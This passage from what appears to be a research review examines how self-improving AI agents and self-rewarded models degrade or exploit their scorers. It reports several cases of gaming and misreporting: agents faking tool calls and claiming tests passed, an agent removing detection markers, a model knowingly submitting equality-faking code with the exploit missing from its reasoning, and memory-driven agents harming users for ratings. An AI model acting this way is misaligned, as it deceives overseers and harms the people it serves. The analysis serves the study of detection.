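|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile (0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
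| FML-Bench, improvement (%) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both later agents beat the original on all four benchmarks. Exploits specific to the selection tasks would not explain this, especially on WeatherBench 2, where agents had to improve a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used for selection.

The later part of the run is less clear. Between steps 47 and 85 the grade kept rising, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved. The MLE-Bench score fell by 0.008, less than the standard error of the difference (about 0.012), and the small changes on the other two benchmarks were also within the noise. This could reflect slight overfitting to the selection tasks, or real improvements that helped only with some kinds of work.

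Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the rewrites had damaged the agent's ability to rewrite other agents. They started six more runs from the step-47 agent, using that agent as the editor in three and the human-designed agent in the other three. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 with the step-47 editor and 0.782 with the human-designed one. There was no obvious damage, but a comparison with only three runs per editor could easily miss a moderate loss.

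Keeping the private grades separate appears to have affected which agents survived. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that AIDE² graded in three runs had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a system that selected on public scores could have accepted them. Both scores are noisy, so some of these rewrites may have been good agents that received low private grades by chance.

### A falling rate of reward hacking

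The team then measured reward hacking on KernelBench, which was not among the selection tasks. They inserted each agent's kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network, giving 38 combinations of kernel and network. They counted a combination as a hack if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast when run alone but either crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup.

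The hacking rate was 55 percent for the original agent, 39 percent for the agent from step 47 and 32 percent for the agent from step 85. The human-designed agent's rate was 39 percent. The private grade had never measured hacking, so selection did not directly reward the decline.

The number of combinations with hacks fell from 21 to 15 and then to 12 over the lineage, so the last drop, from 39 to 32 percent, is a difference of three combinations. If the combinations were independent, a difference as large as the one between 21 and 12 would arise by chance about one time in 20. Many of them share a training program, so the evidence is weaker than that.

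The hacking rate can also fall for a reason unrelated to honesty. An agent that never sped up a kernel in isolation would have a rate of zero, because the rule counts only kernels with a visible gain. Ruling this out requires knowing how many kernels each agent sped up in isolation and how many of those gains remained in training.

The cause of the fall is also uncertain. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score, and the agent has a patch for a faulty scoring script, but Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites changed the hacking rate. They published rates for only one lineage. They also did not run a version of AIDE² that selected on public scores, which would have shown whether separating public from private scores caused the fall.

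These rates can't be compared directly with the 73.8 percent in the workshop study, because that study used other models, 100 steps instead of 20, and a different rule for what counts as a hack.

### Shortcuts that leave no gap

A small gap between visible and held-out scores is weak evidence that a lineage is healthy. Some of the C compilers in SpecBench had a gap of zero because they did not work at all. Damage can also lower both scores together.

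Exploits can also raise both the visible and held-out scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked a team of Claude-based agents to work on the open research problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The researchers scored each method on separate test data. In mathematics, the agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they worked out which language model had written each solution and which models' solutions were more often right. Both shortcuts predicted the correct labels without addressing the research problem, because they used neither the weak model's labels nor the strong model's abilities.

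As Akhbari notes, a held-out split doesn't expose these shortcuts, because they work there too. If the most common answer is usually right in the training data, it will probably be right in test data collected the same way. Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty so that an agent could not predict the label from a coding question's difficulty, but the agents found a different shortcut.

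Simple heuristics can have the same effect. In *EvilGenie*, three of Claude Code's programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests of a problem without solving it in general, because the problem's test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. Randomly splitting such a test suite leaves both the visible and the hidden tests with poor coverage.

An exploit of the testing environment may not depend on the particular tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early runs in which agents found stored result files from previous evaluations, read the expected answer for the current case, and copied it word for word. This would also work on a held-out test if the files contained its answer.

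Held-out answers can also leak through the scores. Wen and colleagues removed the test labels from the agents' workspace, but let the agents submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. Akhbari describes how an agent can submit both possible labels for one example and keep the one that scores higher. With 1,000 test examples, changing one prediction raises or lowers the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If the service reports exact scores, an agent could learn every label in about 1,000 submissions. Limiting submissions suppressed this kind of exploit only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

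AIRA₂, another automated research system that Akhbari describes, divides its data into three parts to prevent such leaks. Agents train on one part, the search uses another for selection, and the third stays hidden from both until the run ends. This protects the final score from selection and repeated submissions, but not from a shortcut present in all three parts.

Exposing that kind of shortcut requires tests from a source where it is unlikely to work. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that their agents had developed on chat preference data to mathematics and coding. Both methods worked on mathematics, but only one worked on coding. They also tried a successful method on a much larger model with Anthropic's production training system, where its gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough, so this failure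 does not show that the original result came from a shortcut.

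## Training curves of models that learn from their own outputs

Most of the lineages so far kept a fixed model and changed the text or code around it. When a lineage changes its model's weights, there is no edit to read. Each training step produces a slightly different model, so a saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, stands in for a generation. The main evidence comes from the curves that developers record during training.

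The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring normally requires a set of correct answers, which is expensive to collect, so some researchers compute the score from the model's own outputs instead. This proxy score depends on the same weights that the training changes.

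### Why agreement works for a time

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote as the reward. The model makes 32 attempts at a maths problem, and the training program treats the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that reach this answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If 14 attempts end in "12" and 9 end in the true answer, "15", the 14 wrong attempts get the reward.

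The vote is often right because correct solutions all end in the same number, while wrong ones tend to end in different numbers. Suppose a model is right in 40 percent of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time. The right answer will almost always win the vote, and training toward it will improve the model.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how the majority grows. Let p be the probability that an attempt gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update changes p to

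p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the majority answer's probability p grows from 40 percent to 64, then 83, then 93. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but p still approaches 100 percent if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so the probability of a wrong majority answer grows just as fast.

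The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Training changed the model's preferred answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it strengthened the preference the model already had.

This process, called sharpening, explains why improvement stops, but not why accuracy would collapse. If the first vote is right on 60 of 100 problems, sharpening alone takes accuracy to 60 percent and leaves it there. Accuracy can fall to near zero only if the majority answers change. Shafayat's team points out that a model can earn the full reward by giving every problem the same answer.

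### Agreement rises while accuracy falls

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with self-assigned rewards on DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 competition problems, and tested it on three separate sets of contest problems. Test accuracy at first rose about as fast as in a run that used true answers, and roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the self-assigned reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with "1", surrounded by unrelated words and symbols.

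In a comparison run that used true answers, accuracy kept improving, so long retraining did not by itself ruin the model. In a second comparison run, the starting model voted once on every problem and the researchers kept those labels throughout training. Many of the labels were presumably wrong, but training remained stable and accuracy roughly matched the original method's peak. The collapse therefore seems to require a scorer that changes with the model, which fits exploitation better than general damage from repeated changes to the weights.

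He, Zuo and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They also tracked how often the vote gave an attempt the same reward as the true answer would have. This agreement fell while the vote-based reward rose. Nearly every training setting led to a decline, though the timing varied, and their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

How soon a model collapses also depends on the starting model. With one set of deliberately aggressive settings, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps, with collapse defined as the rewards' accuracy falling below 1 percent. The models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers.

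Small training sets are an exception. In runs of 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base did not collapse when it trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. Shafayat's team suggests that when there are only a few problems, a model can settle on a separate answer for each, after which the vote no longer pushes it to change. A constant supply of new problems favors a rule that produces agreement on all of them.

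He, Zuo and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was usually wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong and the reward was near its maximum and still rising, yet accuracy on two contest tests had improved. A widening gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems therefore does not prove that the model is getting worse elsewhere.

### Five rewards that fail in different ways

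A majority vote measures agreement between attempts, while other self-assigned rewards use token probabilities to measure the model's confidence in a single attempt. He, Zuo and colleagues trained the same small model with five rewards, tuning the settings for each.

| Reward | What raises it | Result of continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Slow decline |
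| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens chosen | Repetitive text |

Each reward fails because of how it is calculated. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a 10-token answer and 0.00003 for a 100-token one, so the probability reward favors short answers. A model can raise the average log-probability, by contrast, by adding text that is easy to predict. If an answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and the model adds 900 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the average rises from −0.22 to −0.03, even though the added tokens contribute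 nothing to the solution.

The symptom changed with the reward formula, which is some of the best evidence for exploitation in a lineage that changes its weights. Accumulated damage might make answers shorter or more repetitive, but there is no reason for its symptoms to depend on the reward formula. Developers with an unexplained decline could therefore repeat the run with a different reward and see whether the failure takes a different form. A slow decline under both rewards would be harder to interpret, since the majority-vote and self-certainty rewards produced similar curves.

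### A pass rate that rose to 81 percent and then fell

In all of these runs the proxy score stayed high as the model got worse, but *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a run in which the proxy score fell. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote solutions to programming problems, and an external grader ran each program and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The share of attempts that passed rose from 25 to 81 percent in about 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

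The fall in reward rules out an exploit that was still working at the end, because such an exploit would have kept the reward up. Scorer drift is also ruled out, since the grader did not depend on the model's own judgments. The pattern is closer to damage in an ability that the scorer tests, which lowers the proxy score and true performance together.

The rise is harder to interpret. The same grader measured the whole curve, so the 81 percent could include programs that exploited weak tests. The fall could also reflect the loss of an output format rather than of programming skill, as in many of the failures after He's edits to an agent's instructions. Someone would have to read programs from the peak and the end of the curve to settle either point.

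Lin argues that continued training made the model rely on a narrow set of brittle habits and overwrote its broader coding ability, but the training experiments tracked only the pass rate, which cannot confirm this. Penalizing divergence from a reference model did not prevent the problem. With a strong penalty, three successive 50-step training periods ended with pass rates of 7, 10 and 8 percent. Without a penalty, they ended at 6, 75 and 22 percent.

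These scores are also very noisy. The nine starting scores in Lin's comparison of penalties are all multiples of one-sixteenth, allowing for rounding, and training used 16 attempts per problem, so some of the scores may come from a single problem.

To test whether the decline was lasting, Lin restarted training from checkpoints of the 200-step run. After 20 more steps, the model from step 50 scored 81 percent and the model from step 150 scored zero, which suggests a permanent loss. But their average scores over those 20 steps were almost the same, at 27 and 24 percent, and the model from step 150, which had supposedly collapsed, began the test at 41 percent.

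Lin also ran chains of ten 20-step training periods with five random seeds. Each period's final score was on average 17.6 points below its highest score. The winner's curse would produce a gap even in a model that never changed, and independent errors with a standard deviation of 9.4 points would be enough to make the average gap that large.

Comparing the start of training with the end avoids this problem. In one held-out comparison, the pass rate fell from 25.0 percent before training to an average of 12.3 percent after five periods. But in a separate evaluation on problems of matched difficulty, models trained the same way for five periods scored 41.5 percent, higher than a much larger untrained model. The 200-step curve shows what damage could look like, but it is weak evidence of how often damage occurs or whether it lasts.

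### How far the loss spreads

Testing a model on unrelated tasks may help to show whether it has learned an exploit or its writing has degraded in general. An exploit that changes only how the model gives its final answer may leave its other abilities intact, whereas general degradation should also worsen its performance on unrelated tasks.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) compares two models' failures on the same problem, which was to simplify a nested fraction to m/n and give m + n. A model trained by majority vote correctly simplified the fraction to 109/33 and calculated 109 + 33 = 142, but then put "0" in the box for the final answer. A model trained to minimize entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

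The majority-vote model could still do the mathematics. Its reward depended only on the boxed answer, so "0" could win the vote even if the working stayed the same. A test that scored only the boxed answer would show a complete loss of ability on this problem, but a person reading the solution would see that only the last line was wrong. Repetition, by contrast, would prevent the model from finishing almost any task that needs a written answer.

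This suggests that the entropy reward should harm performance on unrelated tasks more, but the paper's benchmark scores do not show this. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH, a set of 7,500 maths problems, and tested it on other kinds of task.

| Test | Before training | True answers | Entropy reward | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 39.2% | 47.0% | 43.4% | 46.8% |
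| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 9.9% | 9.6% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Reasoning about code (CRUX) | 25.4% | 31.9% | 24.6% | 31.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1% | 34.3% | 33.5% | 33.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.3% | 47.5% | 54.7% | 48.0% |

The only large loss was in following instructions. It was smaller with the entropy reward than with the majority vote, and largest, at nearly ten points, with training on true answers. A model can therefore lose an unrelated skill while it learns real mathematics from a sound scorer. This is catastrophic forgetting, and developers would have misdiagnosed it if they had treated any loss outside the trained task as a sign of hacking.

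These scores probably do not describe fully collapsed models. In another of the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base trained with the entropy reward still solved 80.8 percent of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It also scored above its starting level on all four non-mathematical tests, by about seven points on each of the two coding tests and by less than two on the others. A model that only repeated itself could not have achieved these results. Testing whether repetition harms unrelated tasks more than a false final answer does would require comparing checkpoints from after the collapse.

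Majority voting does not always leave the working intact either. The model that answered "1" to everything also lost its working, even though it trained on the same kind of reward as the model that answered "0". How much a model loses may depend on how long training continues after the exploit appears, as well as on the type of reward.

Damage can also be narrow. Hintze's controller lineage lost the use of three letters while its game score was perfect. A broad loss is therefore better evidence of how much a model has changed than of why it changed. Developers can learn more from a broad loss if they test unrelated tasks at several checkpoints and grade the working separately from the final answer. They should also run the same tests on a model trained for the same number of steps with true answers, which shows how much forgetting to expect without an exploit.

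### Entropy and distance from the starting model

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain of one. Self-assigned rewards usually lower entropy, and He, Zuo and colleagues found that it fell faster when rewards came from a majority vote than when they came from true answers. But the collapsed model that Shafayat and colleagues described had very high entropy, because the text around its answer was close to random.

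Both results can follow from rewarding agreement, since the vote depends only on the final answer. A model can be unpredictable from one token to the next and still always finish with "1". It helps to measure the variety of final answers separately, by counting how many problems receive the same one. If one number becomes the answer to almost every problem in a varied set, the model's answers no longer depend on the questions. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it would miss a model that had settled on a different wrong answer for each problem.

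High entropy at the start does not protect a model from collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues compared base models with fine-tuned versions from two model families, and the base models collapsed sooner despite having higher entropy. They conclude that entropy is a consequence of sharpening and does not determine whether sharpening helps. In the practitioner's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) likewise treats a rising reward with falling test scores as a separate symptom from entropy that collapses and then explodes. Verma recommends checking the components of the reward in the first case, and entropy, the spread of rewards and answer length in the second.

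The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, introduced with Wahi's bound, measures how far behavior has moved. In the run where the model ended up answering "1" to every problem, this divergence rose sharply just as test accuracy began to fall. When training used the easiest third of the same problems, the model did not collapse within three passes through the data, and the divergence stayed only slightly above that of training on true answers.

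A sudden rise in a model's divergence from its starting point helps date a change, but the size of the rise does not identify the cause, because successful learning and damage both move the model away from where it started. A model can also collapse while its divergence is small. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the measured divergence was 0.057. It was only about twice that on 512 problems, yet the model collapsed in that run.

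Developers also need to know whether a divergence is an average per token or a total for the whole answer, because Wahi's bound on the proxy gap requires the total. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a 500-token answer. If scorer errors span the full range from 0 to 1, the bound is √(5/2), or about 1.6. This is more than the largest possible change in the gap, so the bound is uninformative.

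### Exploitation and damage in the same run

The repeated "1" and the nonsense around it may reflect reward hacking followed by degradation. Answering "1" every time exploited a flaw in the scorer and raised the reward, but the nonsense need not have raised it. Once the model could reach agreement without solving the problem, losing the ability to write a solution no longer lowered the reward. That ability could then decay, much as Hintze's models forgot facts that did not affect selection.

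Damage to the model's skill could also come before reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues saw an earlier collapse on harder problems, and suggest that the model then finds it easier to learn to agree with itself than to learn the task. A model that has lost some of its skill is in a similar position, because problems it used to solve are now hard for it. The first sign might then be a small fall in held-out accuracy while the reward stays level, followed by a jump in the reward when the model finds a way to agree with itself.

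A model that begins to exploit its own checks does not always collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues trained models on arithmetic puzzles where the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and then check its own solution. Around step 200, reward accuracy fell as the model began to exploit its checks, but it later recovered to above 50 percent. The share of puzzles solved correctly rose throughout. Checking whether an expression equals a target is easier than finding the expression, which may be why the exploit did not lead to collapse.

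Developers would need checkpoints from before and after each sharp change in the curves, because the order of events can't be recovered from the final checkpoint alone. They would also need separate scores for the final answers, the working and some unrelated tasks. If the answers become uniform while the working is still correct, and the working deteriorates only later, reward hacking came first. If the working deteriorates while the answers still vary from problem to problem, degradation more likely came first.

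## Reading the edits and the agent's reasoning

A gap between visible and held-out scores can come from stored answers, an overfitted heuristic or an unfinished program. When a lineage changes its scaffold, someone can find out which by reading the edits. Many agents also leave a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while it works out what to do. The trace may show why the agent made an edit.

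### The agent that removed the markers

The DGM's run on faked tool use shows that a score can leave out much of what an agent did. When its context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of making the call. In one log it reported that six unit tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none. According to Sakana AI, such logs stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later assumed its untested changes had been tested.

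Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 rounds to see if it could fix this. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks because they thought an agent that faked tool use on one would probably do so on the others. On each task, an agent earned up to one point for a log without faked calls. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools every time it called the model. The score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

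The researchers detected faked tool calls by having the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it ran a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers instructed the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking functions from the agents, because exploits were more frequent when agents could see those functions.

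The second-best agent, node 96, scored 1.67 without exploiting the check. Its ancestors first improved the record of tool calls, which made fakes easier to detect, and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a faked call from the output when no tool had run. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by replacing the lines that wrote the markers, which disabled the check without solving the problem.

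If each point was all or nothing, a score of 1.67 means full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third. In that case, the two agents differed by one point on one task, and selecting on the score would favor the exploit.

Node 114's edit looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the check. The new code still records each tool's name, input and result, but according to a comment, it uses a structured format instead of text markers. Programmers often make changes like this. The edit was an exploit because the scorer depended on the markers, and a reviewer could see this only by comparing the edit with the scorer.

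Node 96 is less clear-cut than its label suggests. Deleting a faked call also deletes any marker inside it, so the score could rise even if the model faked calls as often as before. But if the deletion happens before the text returns to the model, it keeps a false test result out of the agent's context, which is a real benefit.

### The agent that repaired a scoring script

An edit to the scorer can be a bug fix rather than an exploit. In AIDE²'s run, the scoring script for one task crashed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues report that the agent from step 85 contains a small patch that prevents these crashes. The agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode".

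This patch can also raise the score. Suppose a solution passes nine of ten test cases. The broken script scores it at zero, while a sound patch correctly scores it at 90 percent. A patch that counted the failed case as a pass would score it at 100 percent and would be an exploit, though it might be just as short and have the same description.

Developers can tell a repair from an exploit by running the old and new scoring scripts on solutions whose quality they already know, including bad ones. A repair should raise the scores of solutions that the old script wrongly failed and leave bad solutions with low scores, while an exploit should raise the scores of bad solutions as well.

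Even a sound repair makes it hard to compare scores from before and after. If the patch affected the private grade, part of the last rise in that grade came from more accurate scoring rather than a better agent. The results on the four outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

### Questions to ask about an edit

These cases suggest three questions for anyone reading an edit:

- **Does it touch the measurement?** The measurement includes the tests and the scoring script, but also any logs, markers or stored results that the scorer reads.
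- **Would it help if the scorer were perfect?** For an edit to the scorer itself, the question is whether the score matches true performance better afterward.
- **Does it break an instruction?** A clear instruction makes it harder to explain an edit as a reasonable reading of the task.

| Edit | Touches the measurement | Helps with a perfect scorer | Breaks an instruction | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
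| Node 96 deletes faked calls | Yes | Yes, if it keeps false results out of the context | None reported | Partial fix |
| Node 114 replaces the markers | Yes | No | Yes | Exploit |
| AIDE² patches the scoring script | Yes | Makes the score more accurate | None reported | Repair |
| *HarnessX* adds conflicting reminders | No | No, once they conflict | None reported | Damage |

The second question is the most useful. The C compiler that stored its answers in a table left the tests alone, but the table would have been useless under a perfect scorer. Reading an edit isn't always enough to answer the question, because the edit may not do what it seems to do.

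Another of AIDE²'s edits illustrates this. The agent from step 85 has a rule meant to reduce the winner's curse, in which the agent chooses a solution because of one lucky high score. The rule penalizes each solution by its distance from the median of the best ones, but the penalty leaves the solutions in the same order. When the researchers replayed the rule over the held-out runs, it never changed the agent's choice. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the evolved agents improve performance and which are unused leftovers.

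Reading is also better at finding exploits than accumulated damage. A single edit can contain a whole exploit, but a reviewer who approves edits one at a time could approve all five reminders in *HarnessX*. Finding that kind of damage requires reading the whole current scaffold and testing what happens when you remove parts of it.

### What "deliberate" can mean

Developers who find an exploit usually want to know whether the agent meant to cheat. An exploit can arise from blind selection, from a model that produces it without describing it as an exploit, or from a model that reasons about the scorer and decides to exploit it.

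Blind selection can produce behavior that looks planned. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, including one about small programs that copied themselves. To keep them from evolving to copy faster, a researcher tested each mutant in isolation and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying still sped up, because the programs evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them. The programs could not reason about being tested, but the test removed only the fast copiers that showed their speed. So an agent behaving differently inside and outside a test doesn't prove that it planned to deceive anyone.

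Node 114's published edit fits either of the other two categories. The agent could not see the checking functions, and its comment gives an ordinary programming reason for the change. It may have been tidying the log in a way the scorer happened to reward. It may also have inferred from the instruction about the markers that the score depended on them.

An experiment can show that a reward caused an exploit even when the model's reasoning is unknown. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two small models answer questions and grade their own answers. In one version of the training, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model graded itself in the same way, but its reward came from an external measure. Any difference between the two versions should therefore come from the reward.

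On a summarization task, self-assigned grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale of 0 to 1 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not. The 0.55 looks like plain overconfidence, although some of it may come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The remaining 0.37 is the effect of the reward, which lowered accuracy as well as raising grades. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was about 0.05 when the model could set its own reward and about 0.20 under external scoring alone.

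Models sometimes exploited the reward while continuing to do the task. When Mistral-7B graded its own arithmetic, it inflated its grades but still answered about 75 percent of the problems correctly.

### A model that learned to reason about its tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a model from its first honest solutions to exploits that it knew were wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using a test program with three known flaws. One flaw let a solution pass by returning an object that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared it with. They did not show the model the tests or a list of the flaws. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the flawed tests but under 10 percent on a complete set.

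During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of solutions. They asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and what would let it pass without being correct. Two other language models rated the answers.

| Development | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Model judges whether solutions are correct | 27 |
| Model predicts what the flawed tests will accept | 47 |
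| Model explains how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Sustained hacking begins | 164 |

The model also became less likely to defend hacked solutions as correct. It defended 82 percent of them at step 40 but only 14 percent at step 200, when it acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong. In one trace from step 140, the model wrote that its object only faked equality, but submitted it because the tests would accept it. Earlier, the model had apparently mistaken the same exploit for a solution, but now it was using it knowingly.

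The answers also helped to predict hacking. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 percent of current solutions were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was about 5 percent for those with low scores on the three questions and 37 percent for those with high scores. Developers who looked only at current behavior would have treated these checkpoints as equally safe.

A model that understands an exploit may not be using it, since a good reviewer also needs to understand exploits. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests at about step 180, the hacking rate fell from 40 percent to 3 percent, but the model's answers about exploits barely changed. They brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

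Some evidence suggests that this understanding helps cause hacking. Beigi and colleagues found patterns of activity in the network that correlated with the three abilities. Suppressing these patterns lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without the flawed tests fell only from 61 to 59 percent. The experiment covered only programming tasks and three known flaws, so reasoning about a human or a language-model judge might develop differently.

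### When the reasoning never mentions the scorer

A trace that describes a plan to fool the scorer is strong evidence of exploitation, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty. Beigi and colleagues compared the model's answers to direct questions with the reasoning it had written while solving the problems. About 32.7 percent of the exploit recognition in the answers was missing from the written reasoning.

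This figure is not a rate of concealment, because a model may notice a flaw only when asked how a solution could pass without being correct. The model's internal activity matched its answers even where its written reasoning didn't mention the flaw, but the researchers measured that activity after asking the question, so it doesn't show what the model had recognized earlier.

The figure does give a rough idea of how much a reader could miss. Suppose developers think there is a 50 percent chance that an agent knowingly used an exploit, and that if it did, its trace would reveal this two times in three. If the trace contains nothing suspicious, the chance falls to 25 percent. Reading ten more traces from the same agent may add little, because whatever kept the reasoning out of one trace could keep it out of the others.

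In a lineage, an agent inherits its parent's code but not necessarily the reasoning behind it. A model might think carefully about an exploit while writing it into the scaffold, and every descendant could then run that code without thinking about the scorer. The newest agent's traces would show no sign of intent to exploit the scorer. Developers need to read the trace from the generation in which the exploit first appeared, so they need to keep the traces from every edit, including those by agents that look unimportant at the time.

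Actions are often easier to check than reasons. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in text games so that software could record when agents exploited them. In some games, a simulated file system contained a hidden file with the solution, and the software recorded a hack whenever an agent opened it. Forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models tested but did not eliminate them. An agent that exploits a flaw after such a ban has broken an instruction, whatever its reasoning trace contains.

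Planted flaws can't reveal exploits that nobody anticipated, and an agent that opens a planted solution file might only be exploring and never use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened hidden solutions in 1.8 percent of runs but exploited planted bugs in 36 percent, so a clean result on one kind of flaw is weak evidence about another.

### Memory that leads to exploitation

Records of past tasks, like libraries of skills, can make an agent perform worse without any reward hacking. *Hippo* (2026) tested an agent that kept adding experience from its successes and failures without merging or revising it. The agent's early gains faded, and it eventually performed worse than an agent with no memory.

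An agent can also learn from its memory to exploit its scorer. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included records of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, top models copied whatever had earned good feedback, even when it harmed the user or the business. For example, an agent whose records showed good feedback for reassuring patients suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The models never did this when the researchers removed the memory.

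The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the 60 percent figure measures how models respond to misleading records, not how often agents acquire them. In a separate simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behavior was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety fell sharply. A later report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), let agents fill their memories with their own successful attempts and found large increases in unsafe behavior across 11 models. It considered helpful-sounding reasoning a key warning sign when the agent's actions exploited the scoring.

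The refund case is hard to assign to a single cause. It resembles damage because the harm came from the agent's accumulated memory, and deleting that memory would remove the harm. But it is also exploitation, because the agent raised its ratings at the business's expense. The ratings help distinguish this case from the kind of decline in *Hippo*. Conflicting or irrelevant memories should lower both the ratings and the quality of the work, while a lesson that exploits the ratings should keep them high.

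One exploit can also make the next more likely. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the earlier games still in their context. The models often played several games before finding the hidden solution, but after one hack they almost always hacked again. All runs of a given model started the same way, so the difference probably came from what was in the context. The agent may just have remembered where the solution was. In a lineage that passes on its memory, a chance discovery could lead to repeated hacking without any change to the code or weights.

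Damage could start this process, as it might in models that reward their own answers. In the same study, the hacking rate rose with task difficulty for most models and games, so an agent with broken tools might turn to exploits its ancestors didn't need, though nobody in that study damaged an agent to test this.

Retraining can weaken a model's resistance to misleading memories while its measured ability improves. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six models that were self-trained on tasks they had invented. The table shows each model's rate of resisting memory-induced hacking and its average score on mathematics tests.

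| Starting model | Resistance before | Resistance after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 37.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.1% | 29.3% | 32.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 61.0% | 34.1% | 39.2 | 44.7 |

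Resistance fell in five of the six models, although mathematics scores rose in all six. The rounded resistance rates all match multiples of 1/41, so the test probably had 41 cases. If so, the smallest fall was two cases and could easily be chance, but the two Qwen3 models each fell by 11 cases, which is less likely to be chance. Self-training seems to have damaged an ability that the training reward did not measure, and the loss became visible only when a misleading memory gave the model something to exploit.

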